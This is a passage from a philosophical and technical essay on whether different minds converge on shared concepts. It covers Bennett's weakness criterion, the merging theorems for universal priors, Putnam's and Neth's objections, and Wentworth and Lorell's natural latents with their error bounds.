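Two minds in the same environment may collect different data, which matters for convergence. A mind that never leaves its room gets no evidence against its beliefs about what is outside and has little occasion to form concepts that describe what is there.

### Simplicity as a matter of form

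Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, builds on Leike and Hutter's result to argue that simplicity is the wrong thing to measure, because it is a property of a description's form, while whether a rule generalizes depends on what the rule does.

In Bennett's framework, the world has states, and a fact is the set of states in which it holds. A vocabulary is a set of facts, and a statement is a combination of facts from the vocabulary that can all hold at once. A statement is simple if it uses few facts. Its *completions* are the statements that contain all of its facts and possibly more, and it is *weak* if it has many completions. "The bird is large" is weaker than "the bird is large, white and facing left" because it can be completed in more ways. When several rules fit the examples, Bennett recommends the weakest one rather than the simplest.

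Suppose fact a holds in states 1, 2 and 4, and fact b holds in states 1, 3 and 4. If our vocabulary contains only these two facts, we need both to say that the world is in state 1 or state 4. If it contains every possible fact, we can express this condition, or any other, with a single fact. Every condition then has a description of length one, so none is simpler than another. Bennett concludes that differences in complexity come from the limits of a vocabulary and are in that sense an illusion.

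Bennett argues that simple rules work so well in practice because of a hidden common cause. People who travel by ambulance die more often than other people, but only because serious injuries lead to both. Similarly, evolution and engineers favour vocabularies that are useful for many purposes, and such vocabularies give weak rules short descriptions. In Bennett's earlier experiments, choosing rules by weakness instead of simplicity improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent.

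Weakness is not a neutral standard, though. Bennett argues for it by assuming that every task expressible in the vocabulary is equally likely. A different vocabulary gives a different set of tasks, so this assumption has to supply the neutrality that was supposed to come from a neutral machine.

Weakness also depends on how a statement is written. The combination of a and b holds in the same states as the single fact "state 1 or state 4", and Bennett's proof treats the two as equivalent. But a completion has to contain every fact in the original statement, and in the full vocabulary each additional fact halves the number of completions. By Bennett's definition, the two-fact version is therefore half as weak as the one-fact version. Weakness also does not settle the question about emeralds. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fix the colour of every emerald, so they are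 equally weak in a vocabulary that treats green and blue alike.

### Different goals and different sensors

Other sceptics dispute the natural abstraction hypothesis without questioning the choice of machine. Harwood argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds share concepts "almost entirely due to similarities present in the systems themselves".

Harwood illustrates this with a game on a 6 by 6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly by listing what to do for each of the 36 squares. A program under pressure to be short will probably group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" instead.

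A second player has the same view of the grid and the same limit on program length, but a different goal. It scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner 4 by 4 block. Harwood expects this player to form the concepts "rim" and "middle" and to have no use for "top half". This is a thought experiment, not a test on trained systems, but the prediction is plausible.

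Sensors and physical limits also affect which concepts a system forms. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and a tarantula exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history would still have no concept of Bulgaria. Defenders could restrict the hypothesis to minds with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, but Harwood warns that this restriction brings the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical minds form identical concepts.

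Martín Soto raised a related objection with Wentworth, using the example of a container of gas. Pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale effects, but a mind that cared only about the position of one particular molecule would seem to have no use for it. Wentworth replied that the collisions are chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, even that mind could not predict where the molecule will be much later any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Soto answered that the right summary then depends on the precision and type of the sensors, so observers with different sensors could have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed.

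Wentworth's main defence, both in that conversation and in the comments on Harwood's essay, is that capable minds outgrow their starting points. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. The more two minds' sensors differ, the more capable the minds need to be before they converge. Wentworth argues similarly about goals. In a game where players learn how to win only near the end, a good player starts by gathering resources and information that would help with almost any goal. Goals of this kind reward general ability, and a mind with general ability can learn whichever natural concepts it turns out to need.

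Wentworth does not accept Harwood's list of restrictions. If capable minds with different goals and constraints failed to converge, he would count that as one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He expects each weaker or more specialised mind to use its own selection of concepts from a single discrete set.

He also argues from efficiency. A mind can reason correctly without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but it may need exponentially more computation or data. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them. Efficiency also depends on the machine, but ordinary computers can simulate one another without anything like an exponential slowdown, so a gap that large is harder to reverse by changing machines than a small difference in program length.

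The pixel game is weak evidence against this version of the hypothesis. It requires no general ability, and its world has almost no structure to discover. The squares start in a random arrangement and do not affect one another, so no part of the grid carries information about any other part. In a container of gas, by contrast, one side does carry information about the other. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 squares into two groups, and only the scoring rule makes one division more useful than the rest. One commenter on the essay adds that if both players shared a board, the first would need the concept "rim" to predict what the second will do.

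However, Wentworth's replies describe what the hypothesis predicts without showing that the prediction is true. Soto accepted that capable minds might expand their sets of concepts until the sets largely overlap, but wanted quantitative arguments that this would happen. A world could in principle make two very different sets of concepts useful, and whether ours does depends on its details.

### How far goals and sensors resemble a machine

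Some differences between sensors are equivalent to differences between universal machines. Suppose one mind receives each image as amounts of red, green and blue, and another as hue, saturation and brightness. Either format can be calculated from the other, so they differ by one of Müller's renamings. Translating in both directions adds at most the combined length of the two conversion programs, and the invariance theorem limits the disagreement as usual.

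A black-and-white camera creates a different kind of gap, because no program can recover the colours from its images. No interpreter exists, so no constant limits the disagreement. The mind needs new data, which it could get by putting coloured filters in front of the lens.

Goals are less like a universal machine. Harwood's two players could use the same programming language and still form different concepts, because their programs have to do different things. Neither a shared reference machine nor more games would remove this disagreement. But it does not arise between two minds that only look for the shortest model of the same data, because they have the same goal.

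Goals and priors can have the same effect on how an agent acts. An agent that likes its room and an agent that expects hell outside it will both stay inside and keep making the same observations. Someone watching them could not tell which one had the unusual goal and which had the unusual universal machine.

Wentworth's point about general ability also has a counterpart for machines. A mind with enough memory and time could use another mind's concepts by running an interpreter, which adds a fixed length to its programs. Humans did something like this when they worked out what honeybees' dances mean, but Harwood points out that this took years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees. The example shows that one mind can learn another's concepts, but the natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that minds will arrive at the same concepts without setting out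 to copy each other.

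## The view that enough data removes the difference

Defenders of universal induction can agree with sceptics that no reference machine is neutral and still claim that the choice matters less as data accumulate. Two minds with different universal priors may make quite different predictions at first, but these will converge if both observe the same world for long enough.

### Why universal priors cannot drift apart

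M_U(x) is the probability that U, fed coin tosses, produces an output that begins with x. This is the version of the universal prior that yields predictions. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M_U(x1) divided by M_U(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. As before, α is the length of the interpreter that runs U's programs on V, and β is the length of the one that runs V's programs on U.

If we feed V random bits, the first α bits spell out the U-interpreter with probability 2^(−α). From then on V behaves exactly like U, so it produces x with probability M_U(x). V may also reach x in other ways, which can only add to the total. M_V(x) is therefore at least 2^(−α) times M_U(x). The same argument works with the machines exchanged, so for every x

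2^(−α) M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ 2^β M_U(x).

Mathematicians say that each prior *dominates* the other. The factor can be enormous, since an interpreter of 200 bits allows a ratio of 2^200, but it does not grow with the data. McQueen and Müller (2026) show how unusual this is in *Realism about the external world* by comparing a fair coin with a slightly unfair one. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time makes a run of n heads 1.02^n times as probable as a fair coin does. That ratio passes 2^200 after about 7,000 heads and keeps growing.

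### From a bounded ratio to merging predictions

A bounded ratio between two priors doesn't guarantee that their predictions will converge. For example, the ratio of M_V to M_U could rise by a tenth at one digit, fall back at the next, and keep alternating forever, so the two priors would make different predictions at every digit. Sterkenburg notes that for each pair of universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

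A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 shows that such sequences have probability zero. It concerns two probability distributions, P and Q, over infinite sequences. P must be *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. The theorem measures disagreement by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, including events about the whole infinite future. If P and Q are updated on the same growing data, this distance shrinks to zero with probability 1 under P.

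A betting argument shows why. Suppose P gives the next digit a probability of 0.5 of being 1, and Q gives it 0.6. The ratio of Q's probability for the data to P's rises by 20 per cent if the digit is 1 and falls by 20 per cent if it is 0. Under P, these outcomes are equally likely, so the expected change is zero. The same holds at every step, whatever the numbers, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games and cannot go into debt. With probability 1, it settles at a fixed value. If that value is positive, P and Q must eventually make nearly the same predictions, since otherwise new digits would keep changing the ratio. Absolute continuity ensures that, with probability 1, the ratio does not settle at zero.

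Universal priors meet the condition in both directions, because each is at most a constant times the other, so any event with probability zero under one has probability zero under the other. Universal priors leave some probability for the output stopping, so the theorem applies once we count stopping as a possible outcome. Two minds with universal priors are therefore each certain that their predictions will merge. Their predictions also merge under the true process μ that generates the data, if μ is computable. Both priors then give μ positive weight, so both dominate it. With probability 1 according to μ, both minds' predictions approach the true probabilities, and hence each other's.

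### How many errors a different machine can add

Defenders can also put an upper bound on the total extra loss from starting with the wrong machine. The *loss* of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. The loss is 1 bit if the prediction assigned the actual digit a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if it assigned 1/4, and 0 bits if it assigned 1.

Sterkenburg derives the limit from the fact that if M_U includes a source μ with weight w, then M_U(x) is at least w times μ(x) for every x. Taking logarithms shows that a mind using M_U has a total loss at most −log₂ w greater than that of someone who knew μ from the start. If the weight is 2^(−K_U(μ)), where K_U(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, the excess is at most K_U(μ) bits over the entire future.

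Suppose a 300-bit program on U generates the data without randomness. Someone who knew the program would have zero log loss, so a mind that uses M_U has a total log loss of at most 300 bits. Each digit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least one bit, so there can be at most 300 such digits. If V needs a 200-bit interpreter to run that program, the limit for a mind that uses M_V is 500 digits.

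For random sources, a related theorem bounds the expected sum of squared Hellinger distances, which measure the difference between the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. The bound is K_U(μ) ln 2, which is about 208 for a 300-bit source and 347 for a 500-bit one.

The two-sided inequality above also lets us compare the two minds directly. On any sequence, even one that no program could produce, their total losses differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. In concrete terms, the defenders' case is that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, rather than a fixed number per observation. But the inequality doesn't determine when the errors will occur, and in the emerald example the first could be in 2100.

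### Asserting only what holds on every machine

The dependence on the machine is more troubling if a universal prior is meant to describe the world rather than anyone's beliefs. McQueen and Müller debate one such theory, *algorithmic idealism*. On this view, reality consists fundamentally of observers' states. A universal prior gives the objective chance of each observer's next state, so different machines would give different laws of nature.

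Müller, who had earlier concluded that nobody can remove the machine-dependent constants, defends the theory without trying to remove them. He limits the theory to statistical claims that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays fixed as the data grow. For example, after n ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is also a one approaches 1 as n increases. This holds even on gruesome machines, because every universal prior gives some weight to an endless sequence of ones.

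By contrast, the theory does not imply that a 1 will probably follow twenty ones. On a one-bit machine whose built-in model is twenty ones followed by endless zeros, the probability of another 1 is less than one half.

McQueen and Müller compare this restriction with perturbation theory in physics, where results hold if an interaction is "small", although nobody has defined exactly how small. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a physicist can often estimate the error by calculating the next term in the series, but nobody can compute a universal prior to check whether a particular string is long enough.

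The restriction also separates the claims that matter for convergence by whether they depend on the choice of machine. Minds with different universal priors eventually make the same predictions about a computable source, whichever machine is used. But temperature may not be a simpler latent than the complete state of the molecules on every machine, because changing the machine can reverse a small difference in description length.

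### Any fixed stretch of data

As before, it matters whether we fix the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, their disagreement per digit shrinks toward zero. If their probabilities for the data differ by a factor of 2^200, that is a factor of about 1.15 per digit over a thousand digits, and 1.00014 over a million. But if we fix the data first, the ratio between two machines' probabilities "can be literally anything", as Sterkenburg puts it. For any particular million digits, some pairs of machines give probabilities that differ by a factor of 2^10,000,000.

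A mind sees a fixed amount of data in its lifetime, so we can't use the merging theorem to determine whether two particular minds will agree within their lifetimes, or whether anyone who has seen a thousand green emeralds should expect the next to be green. The answers depend on how long the interpreters are.

Agreement need not grow steadily either. *Essays on Learning and Induction* (Nielsen 2019) includes an example that shows how a single shared observation can turn agreement into disagreement. Suppose one person gives a probability of 10 per cent that a sealed box contains a ring, and another gives 90. A coin that both consider fair and unconnected with the box is about to be tossed. Both give a probability of 50 per cent that either the box contains a ring and the coin lands heads, or the box is empty and the coin lands tails. Once the coin lands heads, this can be true only if the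 box contains a ring, so the first person's answer drops to 10 per cent and the second's rises to 90.

Nielsen also discusses an objection by the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman that merging theorems show only that Bayesians assign probability 1 to future agreement, which does not guarantee that they will agree. The objection has less force against universal priors than against priors in general, because merging also has probability 1 when the data come from any computable source, and the limit on the difference in total loss holds on every sequence.

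### Putnam's diagonal construction

A harder problem is that no physical mind can compute a universal prior. The usual reply is that a mind can approximate one, for example by running candidate programs for a limited time and extending the limit as its resources grow. But any prior a mind can use must be computable. In a 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior fails to learn some computable pattern.

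Putnam's idea was to build a sequence by always choosing the digit that the prior makes less likely. Take the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for repeated trials with two outcomes. After n digits, of which s were ones, it gives the next digit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. If we choose 0 whenever there is a tie, the construction begins like this:

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Digit chosen | Probability of all digits, including the new one |
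|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/60 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1/140 |

The digits alternate, but Laplace's rule never predicts them better than guessing would. The rule gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n digits together a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the infinite sequence a probability of zero. It loses at least one bit per digit however long the sequence runs, while a two-line program that alternates the digits predicts them with no loss.

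We could fix this prior by adding alternation to its hypotheses, but the construction would then produce a different sequence. That sequence is always computable, because a program can calculate the prior's prediction and print the less likely digit. A universal prior avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can carry out the construction on it.

### Neth's dilemma

One computable prior may give positive probability to a sequence that another rules out. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then does not guarantee that the two priors will merge.

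Nielsen and Rush Stewart worked out what can happen instead. We can divide any P into two parts relative to Q. One part, with a share δ of the total, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The other part gives probability 1 to some event to which Q gives probability zero. If Q gives positive probability to every finite piece of evidence to which P does, then P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to *polarising*, meaning that the total variation distance between them approaches 1, its maximum. P gives probability zero to any outcome in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6.

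Suppose one mind follows Laplace's rule, while another gives 99 per cent to Laplace's rule and 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the digits will alternate forever, starting with 0. The second mind therefore gives polarisation a 1 per cent chance. If the digits do alternate, its confidence in endless alternation rises to 59 per cent after six digits, 97 per cent after ten and more than 99.99 per cent after twenty. The first mind still gives endless alternation a probability of zero and treats each digit as roughly a coin toss. It was certain from the start that the two of them would merge, because the second mind allows for everything the first allows for.

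Neth combines these results into a dilemma for defenders of universal priors. They answer the objection that the priors depend on the choice of machine by saying that the priors merge, and the objection that the priors are uncomputable by saying that we can approximate them. These answers conflict because the guarantee of merging applies to the uncomputable priors, which no physical mind can use, and approximations need not merge. Approximating also requires a second arbitrary choice, which is how to cut off the search for programs. Two minds might use different machines, or the same machine with different cutoffs, and more data is not sure to remove either difference.

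Neth's argument shows that merging is not guaranteed, but not that polarisation is likely. If both minds give positive weight to the process that generates their data, both converge on it whatever else they rule out. A prior that gives positive weight to every pattern computable within some time limit can rule out only patterns that take longer to compute. Two minds with such priors would merge in any world whose patterns were computable within both limits.

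### Replies to the dilemma

Defenders might say that a mind's real probabilities are those of the universal prior, and that it uses the approximation only to calculate them, much as we use 3.14159 for π. Neth doubts that a physical mind can have a prior that it can neither represent nor act on.

The comparison with π also fails because we know how far 3.14159 is from π. As a search finds more programs that output x, its estimate of M_U(x) can only rise towards the true value. But a prediction divides one such estimate by another, so it can move away from the true value before it returns. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach the predictions steadily from below, although one can approach the prior this way. The mind must eventually stop searching and make a prediction, and it can only follow a computable rule for when to stop. The whole procedure is therefore a computable predictor,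 and Putnam's construction applies to it.

Another reply is to require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. They would then merge, but they would also all exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, and universal induction was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. The requirement is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a set of personal assumptions and don't expect everyone to agree. It may also be acceptable to someone who only wants to explain why minds in our world converge. However, anyone who adopts it concedes part of the sceptics' case, because some of the eventual agreement would come from assumptions the minds already shared.

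Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rationality should require minds to rule out the same events, and they want evidence before accepting that real minds do. This condition, absolute continuity, has little to do with how close two opinions are. It fails if one mind gives an event probability zero and another gives it one in a million, but not if they give it 1 per cent and 99 per cent. Earman suggested that sharing such assumptions might be part of what makes people a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the agreement true by definition.

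Sterkenburg is sceptical of the whole approach. Universal priors have the distinctive merit of learning every computable source, but they all share it equally, so it gives us no reason to prefer one machine. No computable approximation learns every computable source. Any computable prediction method, even Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate a universal prior amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Any further argument for a particular machine or approximation is an argument for particular assumptions about the world, and Sterkenburg thinks we should examine those assumptions directly.

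This seems right about what universality can guarantee, but the defenders' limit on extra loss does not require a universal prior. If one mind's computable prior gives weight w to another mind's way of predicting, the first mind's total loss still exceeds the second's by at most −log₂ w. Whether real minds give each other's methods a reasonable weight is an empirical question.

### Agreement about observations only

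Even if two minds come to give the same probabilities to all future observations, as the defenders hope, the proof of this predictive convergence doesn't cover the latents they use. The proof also doesn't rely on simplicity. As Sterkenburg points out, universal priors learn every computable source because they dominate every computable source. We therefore can't infer from merged predictions that the two minds now rank models in the same way.

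A universal prior averages the predictions of all the programs that still fit the data, rather than selecting a single model. For the alternating sequence, one program might count the digits so far and print 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd. Another might store only the last digit and print the opposite one. More data will never distinguish these programs, just as it could not distinguish Alice's and Bob's models of the gas. A mind would track either the count or only the latest digit, depending on which program its machine favours. The count determines the latest digit but can't be recovered from it.

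Merging can therefore lead two minds to agree in their predictions, but this agreement is only the starting assumption of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Concluding that the minds share concepts requires further conditions on their latents. Those conditions must also allow for small errors, because after any finite amount of data, the minds may still disagree slightly about what they will observe.

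## The view that shared abstractions can be defined without a measure of simplicity

Wentworth and Lorell consider two minds that already agree about what they will observe, and ask which of one mind's concepts the other must also have, at least implicitly, whatever model it uses. They answer with two conditions on probabilities. These conditions don't involve programs, so the choice of reference machine can't change whether a concept meets them. The choice can still affect whether the theorem's assumptions hold and how much work it takes to translate between the two minds.

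### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a container of gas. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob with Λ_B. The two models assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, although they may differ in other ways.

A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value:

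P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ), for all values x₁, x₂ and λ.

It satisfies *redundancy* if either observable alone is enough to work it out. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1.

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the bicycle reveals it.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium does so to a good approximation, because it accounts for the connection between the two halves and can be measured in either one. Bob's latent in the earlier example, the complete state of the left half, satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from the right half. A constant latent satisfies redundancy trivially but not mediation, because it leaves the connection between the two halves unexplained.

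Most latents meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error for X₁ is the *conditional entropy* H(Λ | X₁), the average amount of information that someone who knows X₁ still needs to determine Λ. The mediation error is the amount of information that X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who already knows Λ.

### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

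The central result is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. When Bob's latent is fixed at some value λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, since both are Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's.

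One step of the proof relies on Alice's and Bob's models agreeing on predictions. Alice's model implies that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and Bob's model implies this too only because it gives the observables the same probabilities as Alice's does.

With small errors, the result becomes

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_m + ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε_m is the mediation error of Bob's latent, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors of Alice's. Suppose we know Λ_B and want to know Λ_A. Learning X₁ would leave at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty, so it remains to limit how much X₁ could tell us. X₁ gives at most ε_m bits about X₂, and someone who already knew X₂ would have at most ε₂ bits left to learn about Λ_A. X₁ therefore can't supply more than ε_m + ε₂ bits about it.

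If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent whenever Bob's latent fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, there is nothing further to learn from X₁ about X₂. The guarantee therefore requires that X₁ alone determine Alice's latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's latent too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

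A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, in the sense that all the others contain the information in it. "Smallest" refers to information content, not program length.

As the gas example showed, the guarantee runs in only one direction. Each latent determines the other only when both are natural, and the theorem establishes conceptual convergence only in that case. Convergence therefore depends on whether Bob would use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a mind with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest latent that still supports its predictions, and that a mind that can't rely on any single input will tend to track what many inputs reveal. They offer these as intuitions, not proofs. In 2023, before this theorem, Erik and colleagues had noted that no result showed that minds under selection pressure would use natural abstractions. The bandwidth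 suggestion also wouldn't apply if Bob wanted the shortest program, since copying the left half might still suit him better.

### Two thousand coin flips

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the results, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

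The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The majority result satisfies redundancy approximately. The first batch determines its own majority, and someone who saw only the second batch would still be uncertain about it by 0.058 bits on average. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, and a bias within 0.03 of one half has a prior probability of 0.06. In that range the majority is roughly a coin toss, with about one bit of uncertainty, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

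According to the theorem, the bias should determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits, which is twice 0.058. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that this limit can be tightened to 0.058 bits, since one of the two redundancy errors is zero. A direct calculation puts the actual error at about 0.04 bits.

The majority isn't a natural latent, though. If the first batch contained 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, and knowing only that most flips were heads doesn't explain why. A mind that tracked only the majority could not recover the coin's bias.

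The bias comes closer to being natural, but an exact bias has infinitely many digits, and no finite batch determines them all, so we have to round it or allow some uncertainty. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how much uncertainty remains when Alice and Bob each see a separate long run from the same source. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data, which halves the variance of her estimate and so reduces her uncertainty by half a bit. The reduction is the same however long the runs are, so even if Alice knows the bias to many decimal places, she still has half a bit less information about it than the two runs provide together.

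The shortfall is small for Carol's coin, since one batch gives about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and both together give about 4.9.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either of two variables alone and accounts for everything they have in common. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how fragile this condition is. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it. The result of the toss is an exact natural latent. If noise replaces the copy with a fresh toss one per cent of the time, the mutual information, which is the number of bits either variable gives about the other, falls only from 1 to 0.955. But every combination of X₁ and X₂ is now possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from either variable alone, and there is no longer an exact natural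 latent.

The essay relates this to two measures from the 1970s. Gács and Körner counted the bits that both sides can extract with certainty. Wyner counted the bits that a latent must contain to account for all the dependence between the two sides. Gács and Körner's measure is never more than the mutual information, Wyner's is never less, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. For a fair coin flip and a copy of it that is wrong ten per cent of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits.

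So in a noisy world the theory has to work with approximations, and how good these can be depends on the noise. For two observables that follow a joint normal distribution, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the best possible trade-off between the errors. A latent that explains less of the connection between them is easier to recover from one observable alone. For two very similar but not identical observables, the best compromise leaves each error at about a fifth of a bit. An error of that size hardly matters if the observables share twenty bits, but if they share only half a bit, it leaves little worth calling a common concept.

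That calculation allows latents that are partly random, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's definition requires a latent that the observables nearly determine. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) connects the two by proving that whenever a random latent over two finite observables has a total error of ε, some function of the observables has a total error of at most 1,771ε. Lorell produced the proof with the help of language models, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Later proofs reduced the multiplier to 96, and it can't be lower than about 1.9. With a multiplier of 96, the result is useful when the original error is a thousandth of a bit. But if the three original errors are each a fifth of a bit, it guarantees only that the new latent's error is less than 60 bits, which is too weak to be useful for a concept that contains five bits of information.

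Older theorems in Wentworth's programme avoided errors by taking infinite limits. One of them concerns the information that survives as the distance from a system goes to infinity. Erik and colleagues objected that the concepts we care about belong to finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise destroys that information long before it could reach another galaxy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, objected similarly to a theorem that needed infinitely many variables. He argued that it could not explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted the point about infinite limits and later admitted that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The 2025 theorem largely meets this objection, since it applies to as few as two observables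 and quantifies the error.

### Nearly equal predictions

The theorem is robust to small errors in mediation and redundancy, but much less robust to small differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an essay from the same research programme, shows this with a counterexample.

A channel takes in a random million-bit message, X₁, and outputs another million bits, X₂, which are a copy of X₁ if the channel works and unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works and gives a probability of 2^(−50) to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and gives a probability of 2^(−50) to its working. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. Yet the natural latent in Alice's model is the whole message, while the one in Bob's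 model contains no information. Both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

This is one way the choice of reference machine can matter again. If Alice's machine favours the working channel by 50 bits and Bob's favours the broken one by the same amount, the two-way translation overhead between their machines need only be 100 bits, and two of the most concise languages known have a measured overhead of 747 bits. But the disagreement would not last long in a world with many transmissions, because a single message that came through intact would give Bob about a million bits of evidence that the channel works. The problem arises only when the two minds have not yet seen anything that bears on their disagreement, as with emeralds before the year 2100.

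Alice expects a copy and Bob expects noise, so their predictions are almost as far apart as possible in total variation distance, the measure used in the merging theorem. Enough shared data would therefore rule out this example, but not every example like it. Suppose Alice gives the working channel a probability of one in a thousand and Bob gives it zero. The distance between their predictions is now only 0.001, but Alice's natural latent is "the message if it gets through, otherwise nothing", which contains about 1,000 bits on average, while Bob's is still empty.

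As a partial repair, the essay constructs a particular natural latent instead of allowing any, by redrawing each observable at random from its probabilities given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's latents then differ by only about 100 bits in what they imply about the messages. The essay also proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but calls it "mediocre" because it gets worse as the number of variables increases.

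### Dividing the data into parts

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to split the data into X₁ and X₂. Either of them can then re-encode each part separately without changing which latents are natural. For instance, the gruesome device that swaps 0 and 1 after the tenth digit acts on each digit by itself, so the same latents stay natural however we sort the digits into two parts, although program lengths can change.

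The two conditions likewise give no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Two speakers who agree about how every future emerald will look can translate each other's colour words, whichever words they grew up with. The theorem doesn't apply to speakers who disagree about the next emerald, because their predictions differ.

An encoding that mixes the parts can remove redundancy. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are either both to the right of zero or both to the left. The position of either particle determines which side they are on, so the side is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which together contain exactly the same information as the two positions. The centre of mass still determines the side but the separation doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant in this description.

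Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way to divide things up. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a unit rather than use variables that blend five distant regions. A mind's senses won't normally deliver such blends either. How a mind describes each region internally doesn't matter, for the reason just given. Erik and colleagues were not fully persuaded, because it seems reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. They added that many small local changes of description can add up to one that spans the whole system.

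The reply deals well with the choice of machine, because locality is a physical fact that doesn't depend on how anyone measures program length. But locality allows more than one division, since a container of gas can be split into top and bottom or into left and right. This hardly matters for temperature, because every such division gives the same latent. It is an open question how many everyday concepts depend as little on the division, and the theorem doesn't bear on it.

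### Choosing what to summarise

Even with an agreed division, there are far more natural latents than concepts. In Adragna's example of a collection of dogs, what all the dogs have in common is one latent, but any smaller group, such as the grey dogs with three legs, has its own latent that includes whatever else its members share. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. This leaves open which of these latents we should expect a mind to learn.

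One answer is that some latents cover much more of the world than others. "Dog" is useful wherever there are dogs, while the latent for three particular dogs is useful almost nowhere. But coverage can't be the only criterion, since "animal" covers more than "dog" and tells us less about each case. A mind with limited memory has to trade coverage against detail. Description length would provide a way to weigh the two, but measuring it requires a reference machine.

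Soares raised a different worry about the same step. If we define the concept of a window as what we can infer about one window from all the others, we must already know which things are windows. He was not sure whether this circularity made the definition unworkable. A mind might avoid it by starting with rough groups and improving them, but the result could then depend on the groups it started with.

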